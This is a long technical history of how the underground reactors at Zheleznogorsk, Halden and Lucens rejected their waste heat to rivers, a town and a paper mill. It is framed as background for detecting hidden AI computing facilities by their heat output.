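# Underground nuclear reactors at Zheleznogorsk, Halden and Lucens: how their heat was removed, what showed outside, and what this implies for hidden computing

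## Why a reactor inside a mountain still has to send its heat outside

In the 1950s and 1960s, engineers in the Soviet Union, Norway and Switzerland built nuclear reactors inside rock. The three Soviet reactors, by far the largest, made plutonium for weapons in tunnels beside the Yenisei river at Zheleznogorsk, a closed Siberian city formerly called Krasnoyarsk-26. Norway ran a small research reactor in a hillside in the town of Halden for almost sixty years. The Swiss built an experimental power station in a cavern at Lucens, in the canton of Vaud, and lost it to an accident in January 1969. *New Approach to Construction and Management of Underground Nuclear Fusion Power Plants* (Chang, 2018) also mentions underground reactors in Sweden and France.

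These old reactors are relevant to how states could check an agreement to limit or declare large AI computing facilities. A data center turns nearly all the electricity it draws into heat, so one hidden underground would, like a reactor, have to release that heat outside as warm water, warm air or vapour.

### The energy balance

Fission heats the fuel, a coolant takes the heat off the fuel, and from there the energy has few places to go. A power plant sends part of it away as electricity. Part warms the surrounding rock. The rest has to travel outside as heat:

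heat produced = electricity sent out + heat carried out + heat stored in the rock

A mountain can store an enormous amount of heat, but the heat is slow to spread into the rock. A reactor of Halden's size, 25 megawatts, would take a year to warm a cube of granite nearly 200 metres on a side by 50 °C, but the heat would first have to get into the cube. Currents carry heat away in air and water, whereas in solid ground it moves slowly outward by conduction, and as time passes it has to cross an ever thicker layer that is already warm.

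*An Earth Heat Sink Concept for Underground Power Sources* (Garg 1973), a study for the US Navy, considers a large flat plate buried in soil and kept 35 °F (19 °C) warmer than the ground around it. The plate loses about 63 watts per square metre after one hour, 16 watts after 16 hours, and about 1 watt after five months (3,600 hours). The loss falls in inverse proportion to the square root of time. Granite conducts heat better than soil, but not by enough to matter here. After a year, a flat granite wall kept 20 °C warmer than the rock behind it would pass only about 5 watts per square metre, so a 25-megawatt reactor would need about 5 square kilometres of wall. The curved wall of a tunnel would pass perhaps twice as much heat per square metre.

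Military engineers did seriously consider putting heat into the ground in one case, a bunker whose crew has to seal it during a nuclear attack. Garg concluded that soil might be practical for generators of 100 to 500 kilowatts running sealed for perhaps two weeks. He assumed that in peacetime the same installations would reject their heat to the surface by air or water. The US Army manual *Heating, Ventilation, and Air Conditioning of Hardened Installations* (1986) makes the same distinction in its chapter *Waste Heat Disposal*. Heat goes to the atmosphere in normal operation, and to a protected store, usually a reservoir of water in a long tunnel, only while the installation is sealed.

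Tests of bare rock as a heat sink went badly. In *Field Test of a Steam Condenser Heat Sink Concept* (1974), Quinn, Aamot and Greenberg let exhaust steam condense on tunnel walls. Rock fell from the walls and disrupted the measurements, and the team trusted its comparison with theory only for the first few days. Garg also mentions a trial in which thermal stress and moisture caused severe structural failures.

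In a plant that runs for years, the last term of the heat balance is small, so the other two account for nearly all the heat. The operators must also keep letting heat out after they shut the reactor down, because the fuel still produces decay heat, at first about 6 or 7 percent of full power and around half a percent a day later.

### How the heat gets out

A reactor's thermal power, in megawatts thermal (MWt), is the heat that passes from the fuel to the coolant. Its electrical power, in megawatts electric (MWe), is the part of that heat the plant turns into electricity. *A Concept for Underground Siting of Nuclear Power Reactors*, a design study from the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California (Blake, Karpenko and colleagues, 1973), assumes that a plant turns 33 percent of its heat into electricity. The study's 1,100 MWe plant would therefore produce about 3,300 MWt and have to dispose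 of about 2,200 megawatts of heat, while a reactor of the same thermal power with no turbine would have to dispose of all 3,300.

This heat finally goes to a heat sink, which can be a river, the sea, the air, the ground, or a customer who can use the warmth. The simplest way to reach it is once-through cooling, in which pumps draw water from a river, send it through the plant once and return it warmer. If that water passes directly over the fuel, it also carries radioactive material out with it. A closed loop avoids this by circulating the same coolant inside the plant. The coolant gives up its heat in a heat exchanger, where a metal wall lets heat pass between two fluids without letting them mix. A plant may have several loops in a row, each passing its heat to the next. The loops keep the coolant inside the plant, but the heat eventually leaves the site.

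In a power station, one of the loops carries steam, which drives a turbine and then enters the condenser, a heat exchanger where cold water turns it back into liquid. Most of the plant's waste heat leaves through the condenser. The World Nuclear Association's *Cooling Power Plants* explains that designers like sites beside very cold water because a colder condenser lets the turbine get more work from the same heat. Where water is scarce, they use a cooling tower, which passes the heat to the air, usually by evaporating some of the water. Each megawatt of heat removed by evaporation uses about 0.4 litres of water per second, or 35 tonnes a day.

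Depth makes removing the heat more expensive. Blake and colleagues estimated that, for a reactor 400 feet (120 metres) deep, pumping could cost $3.8 million a year more than at an ordinary plant, in 1973 dollars, if the turbines and condensers were at the reactor's level. With the turbines at the surface, the extra cost was about $4,400. In both cases, the insulated steam and feedwater pipes leaked heat into the ground equal to less than 0.04 percent of the plant's electrical output, so the ground did almost nothing to cool the plant. They recommended burying the reactor and its steam generators and leaving the condensers at or near the surface.

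### How much a river warms

The warming of a stream of water follows from its flow and the heat that enters it:

temperature rise = heat / (density × specific heat × flow)

Specific heat is the energy needed to warm one kilogram of a substance by one degree Celsius. For water it is about 4,190 joules. If one megawatt of heat enters a stream flowing at one cubic metre per second, a million joules go into 1,000 kilograms of water every second, and the water warms by 1,000,000 / (1,000 × 4,190), or about 0.24 °C. Twenty-five megawatts would warm the same stream by about 6 °C.

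For a given amount of waste heat, an operator can use less coolant only if its temperature rises more. The 2,200 megawatts of waste heat from the Livermore design would warm 95 cubic metres of water per second by 5.6 °C, or half that flow by twice as much. Air carries far less heat than the same volume of water. Removing one megawatt with a 10 °C rise takes 24 litres of water per second or more than 80 cubic metres of air per second, so a ventilation shaft for hundreds of megawatts would have to be very large.

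Someone who knows a river's flow and its temperature upstream and downstream of an outfall can also use the formula to estimate the heat that went in. The estimate assumes that the warm water has mixed with the whole river and has not yet lost much heat to the air. Water in the thermal plume near the outfall is warmer than the formula gives, and water far downstream is cooler.

### Why anyone put reactors in rock

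Burying a reactor doesn't reduce its heat, and it makes the plumbing harder. The builders did it to contain accidents, survive attack and keep a secret. *Underground reactor containments*, a conference paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, gives the physical argument for the first two reasons. A surface containment relies on the strength of its materials, while an underground one also has the inertia of the mass above it, which only a very large release of energy can move.

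The Halden reactor was put underground for containment. The journal article *Halden BHWR*, from shortly before the reactor first ran, describes the cavern as the containment, and *Forenklet Sikkerhetsrapport*, a simplified safety report by Norway's nuclear decommissioning agency, NND, describes a rock hall that staff can isolate by shutting lock doors. Containment mattered because the reactor was in a town, on the grounds of a wood-processing company. Secrecy cannot have been a reason, because Norway and eleven other countries had signed an agreement to do research there in June 1958, a year before the reactor first started.

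The Swiss had much the same reason. Weibel (2026), in *Switzerland’s brush with nuclear disaster*, writes that the builders chose the sandstone cavern at Lucens "as a safety measure", and Swiss television showed the plans to the public in 1963. Weibel reports that small quantities of contaminated gas escaped through the porous stone in the 1969 accident. Blake and colleagues later raised the difficulty that builders of caverns cannot choose how permeable the natural rock will be. They preferred to build in an open pit and cover the reactor with backfill of known permeability. In their worst case, gas from a ruptured containment moved little more than 3 metres into the backfill before the pressure ran out.

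The builders of Zheleznogorsk, then called Krasnoyarsk-26, more likely put its reactors underground to protect them from air attack than for secrecy alone. *Releases of Radionuclides to Surface Waters at Krasnoyarsk-26 and Tomsk-7* (Waters, Compton and colleagues, 1999) notes that the Soviet state classified everything about its nuclear complex, even the existence of the plants. But that rule also covered the other two plutonium centres, Mayak in the Urals and Tomsk-7 in Siberia, and only Krasnoyarsk-26 was built mostly underground. The depth of the reactors is also consistent with protection from air attack. They lie 250 to 300 metres down, whereas the Livermore engineers thought a pit of about 90 metres was enough to contain the worst accident they could imagine. The rock would have hidden the reactor halls from view even if that was not its purpose.

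This protection stops at the tunnel mouth. The Army manual warns that a river, pond or shallow aquifer is open to attack even when the plant it cools is not, so a bunker needs its own store of water. Such a store can serve in an emergency, but it could not have supplied a plutonium reactor in daily operation, which needed the river.

### The three sites compared

The Soviet reactors were named AD, ADE-1 and ADE-2. AD and ADE-1 share a separate row because ADE-2 was cooled differently. An asterisk marks a figure that sources disagree on or that depends on a definition.

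| Site | Years of operation | Thermal power | Rock | Coolant | Final heat sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheleznogorsk, AD and ADE-1 | AD 1959*–1992; ADE-1 1961–1992 | Gigawatt range | 250–300 m below the surface | River water, once through | Yenisei |
| Zheleznogorsk, ADE-2 | 1964*–2010 | Gigawatt range | 250–300 m below the surface | Water in a closed loop | The town's heating, and the Yenisei |
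| Halden | 1959*–2018 | 25 MWt | 100 m into a hillside* | Boiling heavy water in a closed loop | Neighbouring mill, as steam |
| Lucens | 1968*–1969 | About 30 MWt* | Sandstone cavern | Carbon dioxide gas | Outdoors, through a turbine condenser |

Most of the disagreements between sources are small. At Zheleznogorsk, Waters and colleagues date the start of AD to 1959, and Chang dates it to 1958. Both give 1964 for ADE-2, though some sources give 1965. For Halden, the Norwegian radiation protection authority, DSA, gives 1959, while Radwaste Solutions' *Norway’s Halden reactor takes first step toward decommissioning* (2025) gives 1958. 1959 is the better date, because NND puts the first start in the summer of that year and 1958 was the year of the international agreement.

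Lucens has no single, clear starting date. Swissinfo writes that the station opened in 1962 and first produced electricity on 29 January 1968. The reactor is very unlikely to have been operating in 1962, since the company that built the plant was founded only in 1961. The station received its definitive operating licence in late December 1968, less than a month before the accident. The figure for thermal power is derived from Weibel's account, in which 12 megawatts was about 40 percent of nominal capacity.

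Radwaste Solutions' figure of 100 metres for Halden is the distance into the hillside, not the thickness of rock over the reactor, so it should not be compared directly with the Soviet depth.

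## Plant records from Zheleznogorsk: two reactors cooled straight through by the river and one that heated a town

Stalin authorised a plutonium plant on the Yenisei in 1950. The site, now called the Mining and Chemical Combine, occupies 15 kilometres of the river's right bank, about 60 kilometres north-east of Krasnoyarsk. Its three reactors lie in tunnels under a ridge beside the river, with a reprocessing plant that extracted the plutonium from their used fuel. In a 1992 working paper, Cochran and Norris, two analysts at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, put the reactors 200 to 250 metres down, while Waters and colleagues put them at 250 to 300 metres.

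More than 65,000 prisoners and more than 100,000 soldiers dug the tunnels and some 3,500 rooms, according to Russian press reports that Cochran and Norris collected. *A Letter From Krasnoyarsk* (Rush, 1995) gives the same numbers but calls them a best guess. Staff rode to work by train through a tunnel 5 kilometres long. The tunnels widen in several places to weaken the shock wave of a nuclear explosion. *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia* (Diakov, 2011) says the reactors were built underground to protect them from an American nuclear attack. This is stronger evidence that protection was the main motive than the depth of the reactors alone.

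The reactors' depth underground is a poor guide to how far the pumps had to lift the cooling water. The entrance tunnel starts at the foot of the mountain, by the river, and the ridge stands 370 to 420 metres above sea level in country where the river valleys are up to 350 metres deep, so the reactors are probably near river level, with the rock rising above them. Lifting six cubic metres of water per second takes only about 0.6 megawatts for every 10 metres of height, so even a moderate climb would have needed little power compared with the heat the water carried away.

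### Through AD and ADE-1

AD, the first reactor, made only plutonium. The designers meant ADE-1 to generate electricity as well (the "E" stands for energy), but according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, it never did. Both reactors used once-through cooling, with Yenisei water running directly over the fuel.

Diakov describes the design shared by Soviet plutonium reactors of this kind. The core was a cylindrical stack of graphite blocks, which slow neutrons down so that a chain reaction can continue in natural uranium. Vertical channels ran through the stack, each lined with a thin aluminium-alloy tube. Each tube held a column of about 70 short uranium cylinders, some 7 metres long in all, in an aluminium sheath. Cooling water ran through a 2-millimetre gap between the sheath and the tube. Nitrogen circulated between the blocks to keep the hot graphite from oxidising.

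Hot water corrodes aluminium, so the water needed treatment before it reached the core. Soviet engineers chose more resistant alloys, added sodium dichromate to the water to inhibit corrosion, and kept the water slightly acidic, at a pH of about 6.0 to 6.2. Diakov reports this for the Soviet production reactors in general. The research programme behind it began in 1952, several years before AD started, so AD probably ran on treated water from the beginning.

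Diakov gives no water flow or outlet temperature for Zheleznogorsk. The closest comparison is the older reactor A at Mayak, in the Urals. From 1954 its operators raised the flow to 7,000 cubic metres per hour and the outlet temperature to 95 °C, and the reactor ran at an average of about 600 MWt until 1963. These figures are roughly consistent, because that much heat would warm that flow by about 74 °C.

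The outlet temperature was close to the boiling point of water at normal pressure, so the temperature of the incoming water mattered. In 1949 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb programme, proposed running reactor A at 170 to 190 MWt in winter but only 140 to 150 MWt in summer, when the cooling water was warmer. Water from a cold river such as the Yenisei could take up more heat per cubic metre before it became too hot.

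If the water at Zheleznogorsk warmed by 80 °C, the flow that a reactor of 2,000 MWt needed follows from the formula in the previous section:

flow = 2,000,000,000 / (1,000 × 4,190 × 80) ≈ 6 cubic metres per second

AD and ADE-1 together would have needed about 12 cubic metres per second, less than half a percent of the Yenisei's average flow. At the original design power of 1,450 MWt, each would have needed 4.3 cubic metres per second.

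The Mayak figures allow a rough check on this. Reactor A had about 1,120 loaded channels, so each received some 6.2 cubic metres of water per hour. According to Diakov, the similar ADE reactors at Tomsk-7 had 2,832 channels, of which 132 held control rods. At the same flow per channel, the other 2,700 would take 4.7 cubic metres per second and, with an 80 °C rise, remove about 1,570 megawatts of heat. Removing 2,000 megawatts would take a little over a quarter more water per channel, which is plausible because engineers had already increased the flow in older reactors by widening the gap around the fuel. Even the lower flow would have moved through a 2-millimetre gap at about 7 metres per second, so the water would have gone from river temperature to near boiling in roughly one second.

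The cooling water had to keep flowing while the reactor was running. *Saga of the Siberian Plutonium* says that the Russian production reactors had no emergency system to cool the core if a pipe broke. Losing the water would not automatically stop the chain reaction and could strengthen it.

The once-through reactors at Mayak emptied their water into basins, but Cochran and Norris write that those at Zheleznogorsk returned it directly to the river. If the plant did have a basin, it probably did not hold the water for long. In 1993, when only ADE-2 was still running, the plant's discharges contained manganese-56, which has a half-life of 2.6 hours, so several days in a basin would have removed practically all of it. The water was also noticeably warm. According to a schoolteacher from the village across the river, cited by Rush, the warmth made the discharge site attractive for swimming and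 fishing, though both were officially forbidden.

### Dates and thermal power

Published start dates for AD range from 1957 to 1959, but 1958 is the best supported. Diakov dates the start to 25 August 1958, and Interfax's *Russia closes last plutonium-producing reactor* gives the same year, as do Cochran and Norris. ADE-1 followed in 1961.

World Nuclear News' *Russia starts decommissioning plutonium-producing reactor* dates ADE-2's start-up to December 1963, while Interfax gives 1964. The two dates may refer to different stages of the start-up. Diakov's list of reactors gives January 1961, almost certainly a misprint for January 1964, since his own estimates of ADE-2's plutonium begin in 1964.

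The shutdown dates are clearer. The operators shut down AD on 30 June 1992 and ADE-1 that September. ADE-2 ran until noon on 15 April 2010. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia no longer produces weapon materials* (2010) records that shutdown as the end of Russia's production of weapons material.

The reactors' thermal power is harder to establish. The usual figure of 2,000 MWt each began as an assumption by Cochran and Norris. They judged from a photograph of one reactor's fuel-loading deck that the reactors were about as large as the Mayak reactors AV-1, AV-2 and AV-3, which had 2,001 channels each, so they assumed a power of about 2,000 MWt.

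Diakov, who had Russian documents and memoirs published since then, also estimates 2,000 MWt, but on different grounds. He puts Mayak's three AV reactors at only 1,200 MWt, even after improvements, so a comparison with them would give a much lower power for Zheleznogorsk. He describes the Zheleznogorsk reactors as a later and larger type, designed for 1,450 MWt and eventually raised to 2,000. The two estimates therefore agree partly by luck. Diakov's figure is the better one, and it fits the 1,900 MWt he gives for the similar reactors at Tomsk-7. He allows an error of about 5 percent in the raised power levels and assumes that reactors of this generation took three to five years to reach them.

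The reactors also averaged less than full power over a year, because the operators had to stop them for refuelling and repairs. Diakov estimates that AD and ADE-1 each made about 505 kilograms of plutonium in a normal year. At his rate of 0.87 grams for each megawatt of heat sustained for a day, that corresponds to an average of about 1,590 MWt, or 80 percent of full power. He calculated the plutonium from the power, so his estimate is not independent evidence for the 2,000 MWt figure. The estimate suggests using 2,000 MWt to work out how much the river warmed on a day of full operation, and about 1,600 MWt for a whole year.

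### ADE-2 and its closed loop

ADE-2 had the same kind of graphite core, but pumps circulated its cooling water in a closed loop between the core and steam generators, where it boiled a separate supply of water. The steam drove turbines in an underground power station, which also supplied the town with heat. River water carried off the remaining heat.

ADE-2 must have had a closed cooling loop, although Diakov lists it as a once-through reactor. Cochran and Norris describe a closed loop, as do Waters and colleagues, and World Nuclear News lists steam generators among the equipment workers now have to remove.

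The two arrangements were so closely related that one reactor, EI-2 at Tomsk-7, used both. EI-2 was the first Soviet reactor to make both plutonium and useful energy. It began running in February 1958 with water passing straight through it, because its steam generators and turbine were not ready, and switched to a closed loop in September. The closed loop worked at a higher pressure, and Diakov writes that the added complexity gave the operators trouble in the first years. ADE-1 seems to have used straight-through cooling for its whole life, as EI-2 did for its first seven months.

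Some radioactive material still reached the Yenisei despite ADE-2's closed loop, because river water passed once through the reactor to cool its control rods and then flowed back out. Waters and colleagues found that this water became the main source of the plant's remaining radioactive releases after the other two reactors closed.

A closed loop did not necessarily save river water either. The water cooling AD and ADE-1 could approach boiling point because those reactors had no turbines. ADE-2's turbines needed a cold condenser, so its cooling water could warm only a little. If ADE-2 sent 1,400 megawatts to the river and this water warmed by 10 °C, it would have needed about 33 cubic metres per second, eight times as much as with a rise of 80 °C. The real rise could have been higher, especially if some heat bypassed the turbines, but ADE-2 probably returned a larger and cooler stream than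 either older reactor. Cochran and Norris place its outfall downstream of the one that AD and ADE-1 shared.

### How ADE-2's heat was divided

The share of the reactor's heat that went to the town depends on its thermal power, its electrical output and the town's demand for heat. None of these is known exactly, but rough values are enough to show which share was largest.

The plant had cut its power by 20 percent by the end of 1990, which would have brought a 2,000 MWt reactor down to 1,600 MWt. Power later fell further. Diakov estimates that ADE-2 made about 4.5 tonnes of plutonium from 1995 until its closure, a period when its purpose was to heat the town. At his production rate, that corresponds to an average power of about 900 MWt, including idle time.

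EI-2 is again the nearest guide to ADE-2's electrical output. It supplied 100 MWe, along with 200 megawatts of heat for housing. That electrical output was 25 percent of its design power of 400 MWt, but only 8 percent of the 1,200 MWt it later reached. The estimates below assume that ADE-2 converted 10 percent of its thermal power to electricity. This is well under the 33 percent of a normal power station, because a reactor with aluminium tubes and fuel sheaths has to run cooler and so makes cooler steam.

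The town had between 90,000 and somewhat more than 100,000 inhabitants. If each needed 3 kilowatts of heat in an average January, including a share for schools, shops and workplaces, 100,000 people would have needed about 300 megawatts. In summer they would have needed heat only for hot water, perhaps 40 megawatts including pipe losses.

| Case | Electricity (MWe) | Town heating (MW) | River (MW) | River's share |
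|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 MWt, January | 160 | 300 | 1,140 | 71% |
| 1,600 MWt, July | 160 | 40 | 1,400 | 88% |
| 900 MWt, January | 90 | 300 | 510 | 57% |
| 900 MWt, July | 90 | 40 | 770 | 86% |

In all four cases, the river took more than half of the heat. The town's share would have been larger on the coldest days, when demand might have reached 450 megawatts at −40 °C. If the plant also turned 25 percent of its heat into electricity, a 1,600 MWt reactor would still have sent 750 megawatts to the river, but a 900 MWt reactor would have sent only about 225. Supplying a heat customer of this size could therefore have hidden much of the waste heat in a hard winter if the reactor was running at low power, but not in July.

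The electricity column overstates how much energy left the mountain as electricity, because ADE-2 also powered the underground plant. Pumps, fans and lights there turned that electricity back into heat, which had to leave by water or air like the rest of the heat.

### Why the town kept the reactor running

By the early 1990s Russia no longer needed ADE-2's plutonium. The Moscow Times' *Plutonium Reactor Is Closed* reports that the Defence Ministry stopped buying it soon after the Soviet Union broke up, and the International Panel on Fissile Materials notes that none of it has gone into weapons since 1994. The plant turned it into oxide and stored it.

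ADE-2 kept making plutonium because a reactor of this design cannot produce heat without doing so. The most common form of uranium absorbs some of the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going, then turns into plutonium. At 900 MWt, ADE-2 made nearly 0.8 kilograms of plutonium a day while it heated the town.

In August 1992 the Russian nuclear ministry and the nuclear regulator asked the United States to help them end plutonium production. *Summary of near-term options for Russian plutonium production reactors*, a 1994 Pacific Northwest Laboratories study by Newman, Gesh and colleagues, identifies the obstacle as the reactors' supply of heat and electricity to the Tomsk and Krasnoyarsk regions. ADE-2 and two reactors at Tomsk-7 were the last three plutonium production reactors still operating.

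The obvious replacement was a coal-fired plant already under construction at Sosnovoborsk, 10 kilometres south of the town. *The Cessation of Production of Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Russia* reports that work there had begun more than ten years earlier and then stopped for lack of money. The town's administration at first favoured coal, but some Russian experts thought it better to convert the existing reactors. After June 1994 the government also said it was considering a new gas-cooled reactor for the site.

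Meanwhile, the closing date kept moving. According to the environmental group Bellona (2001), US Vice President Al Gore and Russian Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin agreed in June 1994 that all three reactors would close by 2000. A 1997 agreement aimed to end their production of surplus plutonium in 2002 and 2003, but a government decree then allowed ADE-2 to run until the end of 2006. The reactor ran for more than three years beyond that.

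The United States eventually paid for much of the replacement. It committed $926 million to fossil-fuel plants for the cities that depended on the three reactors, according to The Moscow Times, and Britain, Canada and other countries also contributed. Interfax put the American contribution to the Zheleznogorsk plant at $728 million.

Accounts differ on how completely the town depended on ADE-2. Cochran and Norris mention a fossil-fuel plant above ground that could provide backup power, and Bellona (2003) reported in June that coal and oil boilers were supplying the town's heat and hot water during 20 days of repairs. Rush therefore goes too far in calling the reactor the town's only source of heat and electricity in winter. The operators stopped the reactor for maintenance several times a year, and had done so without incident the previous winter, so the boilers could evidently supply the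 town for a while even in cold weather. The long delay in closing the reactor suggests that they could not have done so for a whole Siberian winter, or at least not at an acceptable cost.

### Taking the heat plant apart

After 2010 the combine unloaded and reprocessed ADE-2's fuel but left most of the equipment in place. It announced the start of dismantling in December 2024. According to *Предприятие «Росатома» приступило к выводу из эксплуатации промышленного уран-графитового реактора АДЭ-2* (2024), a press release from Russia's state nuclear corporation, the work involves removing almost the whole underground heat and power plant. Workers have to take out the pipes, cables, steam generators and heat exchangers, which date from 1963, and then demolish reinforced concrete enclosures and walls.

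Daniil Zhirnikov, who directs the work, said they had to remove more than 200 tonnes of thermal insulation and more than 700 tonnes of metal in one year. These were targets for one year of a first stage due to last two, so the complete heat plant presumably weighs a good deal more. The insulation is clearer evidence than the metal, because its main use is on hot equipment such as steam pipes and heat exchangers. The metal also includes cables and other parts that had nothing to do with removing heat.

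Rosatom expects much more work at ADE-2 than at AD and ADE-1 because, it says, the older reactors served only a military purpose. The combine finished work on those two in 2023 by burying them in place. Nuclear Engineering International reports that each reactor took 8,700 cubic metres of concrete and 37,430 cubic metres of clay.

The comparison is not quite fair, however, because the combine is clearing ADE-2's rooms both to make the old plant safe and to make space for a research reactor that will run on molten salt fuel. It plans to keep ADE-2 itself as a museum. Without the new reactor, it might have left more of the old pipes and steam generators in the mountain.

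## Plant records from Halden: heat delivered as steam to a neighbouring mill

The Halden reactor produced about one percent as much heat as ADE-2 at full power, and a single neighbour, the Saugbrugs paper mill, could use nearly all of it. The mill now belongs to the Norwegian company Norske Skog. Atkins and Oslo Economics (2016), two consultancies that reviewed the plans for dismantling the reactor, report that it sat in the middle of the mill's site and that its operator, the Institute for Energy Technology (IFE), rented the land from Norske Skog.

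Before the reactor ran, its builders had arranged where the heat would go. *The Halden Boiling Heavy Water Reactor*, a conference paper from the 1950s, mentions an agreement that the company would use the steam "as generated under experimental conditions". The wording suggests that the mill had to take whatever steam the experiments produced.

At first the steam was probably of little use to the mill. The builders expected the first load of fuel to limit the reactor to about 115 °C, and they considered 150 °C the safe limit for the fuel's aluminium casing. Steam for the mill had to be cooler than the water in the reactor, so the earliest steam could only have been a little above boiling point. Reaching the intended 230 °C required a different type of fuel.

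### The cavern and the rock above it

In June 2007 a team from the International Atomic Energy Agency spent almost two weeks reviewing the plant's safety. The agency's *Report of the Integrated Safety Assessment of Research Reactors (INSARR) Mission* places the reactor in a hillside on the north bank of the river Tista, in a cavern of 4,500 cubic metres, the volume of a cube with sides of 16.5 metres.

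The rock above the cavern is 30 to 50 metres thick, and several houses stand on top of it. DNV GL's *Fremtidig dekommisjonering av de nukleære anleggene i Norge* (2015), a study for the Norwegian government, gives the same thickness.

The rock and groundwater took almost none of the heat. The walls of such a cavern cover roughly 1,600 square metres. At 10 watts per square metre, a high estimate for rock that has been warming for a year, they would absorb 16 kilowatts. DNV GL reports that about 25 cubic metres of groundwater a day leaked into the reactor hall, where staff collected it and pumped it into tanks. If that water warmed by 20 °C, it removed 24 kilowatts. Together, these would be about 0.2 percent of the reactor's normal output.

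### From boiling heavy water to steam for the mill

Heavy water contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. It slows neutrons while absorbing very few of them. At Halden it also carried heat away from the fuel. The reactor held 14 tonnes of it in 2007, boiling at 240 °C and 33.3 bar.

The heavy water circulated past the fuel without a pump. A mixture of water and steam rose through tubes around the fuel rods, the steam collected at the top of the vessel, and the remaining water sank and re-entered the tubes from below. The steam passed to two steam transformers, heat exchangers in which it condensed and heated ordinary water. The condensed heavy water flowed back to the reactor by gravity at 238 °C.

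The ordinary water circulated in a closed middle circuit. Two pumps drove it through the steam transformers, a steam drum and a steam generator, where it boiled a separate supply of ordinary water to make steam for the paper mill. Two metal walls therefore separated the heavy water from the mill's steam. The middle circuit made the mill's steam somewhat cooler, but presumably also made a single leak much less likely to send radioactive material to the mill.

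| Circuit | Fluid | Temperature and pressure | Main equipment | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-water circuit | Boiling heavy water | 240 °C, 33.3 bar | Reactor vessel, two steam transformers, subcooler | Cavern |
| Middle circuit | Ordinary water in a closed loop | Between those of the other two circuits | Two pumps, steam drum, steam generator | Cavern or entrance tunnel |
| Steam circuit | Ordinary water, leaving as steam | About 205 °C and 17 bar* | Feedwater tank, steam line | Cavern or entrance tunnel, then outdoors to the mill |

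The asterisk marks a figure from the original design. The 1950s paper gives a temperature of 205 °C for the mill's steam, which corresponds to about 17 bar if the steam was saturated (at its boiling point). The paper also describes the steam as coming from the secondary circuit and doesn't mention a third circuit. Either the builders added a circuit later or the paper's summary simplified the design.

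Everything that removed heat from the reactor was inside the rock, up to the point where the steam line left the tunnel. The control room, laboratories, workshops and offices were outside. Nobody could enter the reactor hall while the reactor was running, so the operators controlled it from outside.

The flow diagram in the IAEA report shows purified water entering the plant and steam leaving for Saugbrugs, so fresh water probably made up for at least some of the steam sent out. With cold feedwater, 18 megawatts would produce about 24 tonnes of steam an hour, compared with about 27 tonnes if the mill had returned all its condensate at 100 °C.

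The IAEA report gives the flow of heavy-water steam as 160 tonnes an hour, which cannot be right. That much steam would release about 70 megawatts as it condensed, and a 20-megawatt reactor could produce no more than about 45 tonnes an hour. The report lists the same flow for the subcooler, a heat exchanger that slightly cooled the liquid heavy water before it returned to the fuel, so someone may have copied the figure into the wrong row.

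The equipment for removing heat also limited the reactor's power. It was designed for a total of 25 megawatts, of which the two steam transformers accounted for 9 and 11, which leaves 5 for the subcooler. By 2007 staff had plugged several tubes in the steam transformers because inspections had found problems with the thickness of the tube walls. This cut the transformers' capacities to 7 and 8 megawatts and the total to 20. In normal operation IFE kept the reactor at or below 18 megawatts, well below the usual figure of 25 MWt. IFE planned to replace both steam transformers within two years, so the power may have risen again later.

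### When the mill took no steam

If the mill did not need the steam, the operators could send the heat to the river Tista, probably through a condenser cooled by river water, since the plant's safety report describes a circuit for raw water and cooling. Removing 18 megawatts would have taken 0.43 cubic metres of river water per second if the water warmed by 10 °C. Routinely venting the steam to the air is less likely, because it would have lost about 24 tonnes of purified water every hour.

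The river could probably absorb the reactor's full heat output. The IAEA team found that the reactor's operating schedule depended mainly on the experiments. If the reactor had to stop whenever the mill did, the mill's timetable would have mattered at least as much.

After a shutdown, the operators had to remove decay heat and cool the heavy water gradually, normally by no more than 10 °C an hour. At that limit, cooling it from 240 °C to 40 °C took at least 20 hours.

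The reactor also depended on the mill for electricity, because its grid supply came through the mill. A power failure at the mill could have stopped it from taking steam and, at the same moment, cut the normal supply to the reactor's pumps. The reactor plant had batteries and two diesel generators as backup. The heavy water could have kept circulating without electricity, but the middle circuit needed its pumps.

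### How much heat the mill took in a year

As of 2007, IFE ran the reactor day and night for 28 weeks a year and used the other 24 for maintenance and changing experiments. At 18 megawatts, the reactor would have produced about 85 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of heat in those 28 weeks (4,704 hours).

The mill's share depends on how often it took the steam and on where the subcooler's heat went. About 30 percent of the heat needed to turn cold water into steam at 205 °C goes into bringing the water to boiling point. The subcooler handled up to a quarter of the reactor's heat, so the designers could have used it to warm the feedwater, or they could have sent that heat to the river. The estimates below cover both possibilities and assume that one percent of the heat escaped into the air and rock, mostly from hot pipes.

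| Case | Mill (GWh) | River (GWh) | Air and rock (GWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill always takes the steam; subcooler warms the feedwater | 84 | 0 | 1 |
| Mill takes the steam 90% of the time; subcooler warms the feedwater | 76 | 8 | 1 |
| Mill takes the steam 90% of the time; subcooler heats the river | 57 | 27 | 1 |

On these assumptions, the mill took at least two thirds of the heat. That is a larger share than the town took from ADE-2, because Halden had no turbine and a paper mill needs steam all year to dry paper.

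The mill was an important outlet for the reactor's heat, but the reactor met only a small part of the mill's demand. *Notat Energi* (Bernhard 2025), a planning document for Norske Skog, lists the mill's sources of heat in 2022. Bark and sludge supplied about 110 GWh, waste wood and chips about 140 GWh, and heat recovered from pulping about 320 GWh. The reactor's 57 to 84 GWh would have been 10 to 15 percent of that total. The share was probably lower while the reactor was running, because the mill was bigger then. The mill shut down one of its three paper machines in late 2020, and it used about a third more electricity in 2018 than in 2022.

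The mill also had to manage without the reactor for almost half of every year. The Halden reactor could close for good even though it supplied heat, whereas Russia had to keep ADE-2 running for that purpose. Bernhard notes that the mill has since phased out both oil and the reactor's heat.

### What the heat did to the Tista

The Tista is a small river compared with the Yenisei. NVE's *Halden kraftproduksjon AS* (2012), a licensing decision by Norway's water and energy directorate for a small hydropower plant at Tistedalsfossen, gives an average flow of 22.1 cubic metres per second and a typical low flow of 11. If all 18 megawatts went into the river and mixed completely, the water would warm by:

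18,000,000 / (1,000 × 4,190 × 22.1) ≈ 0.19 °C

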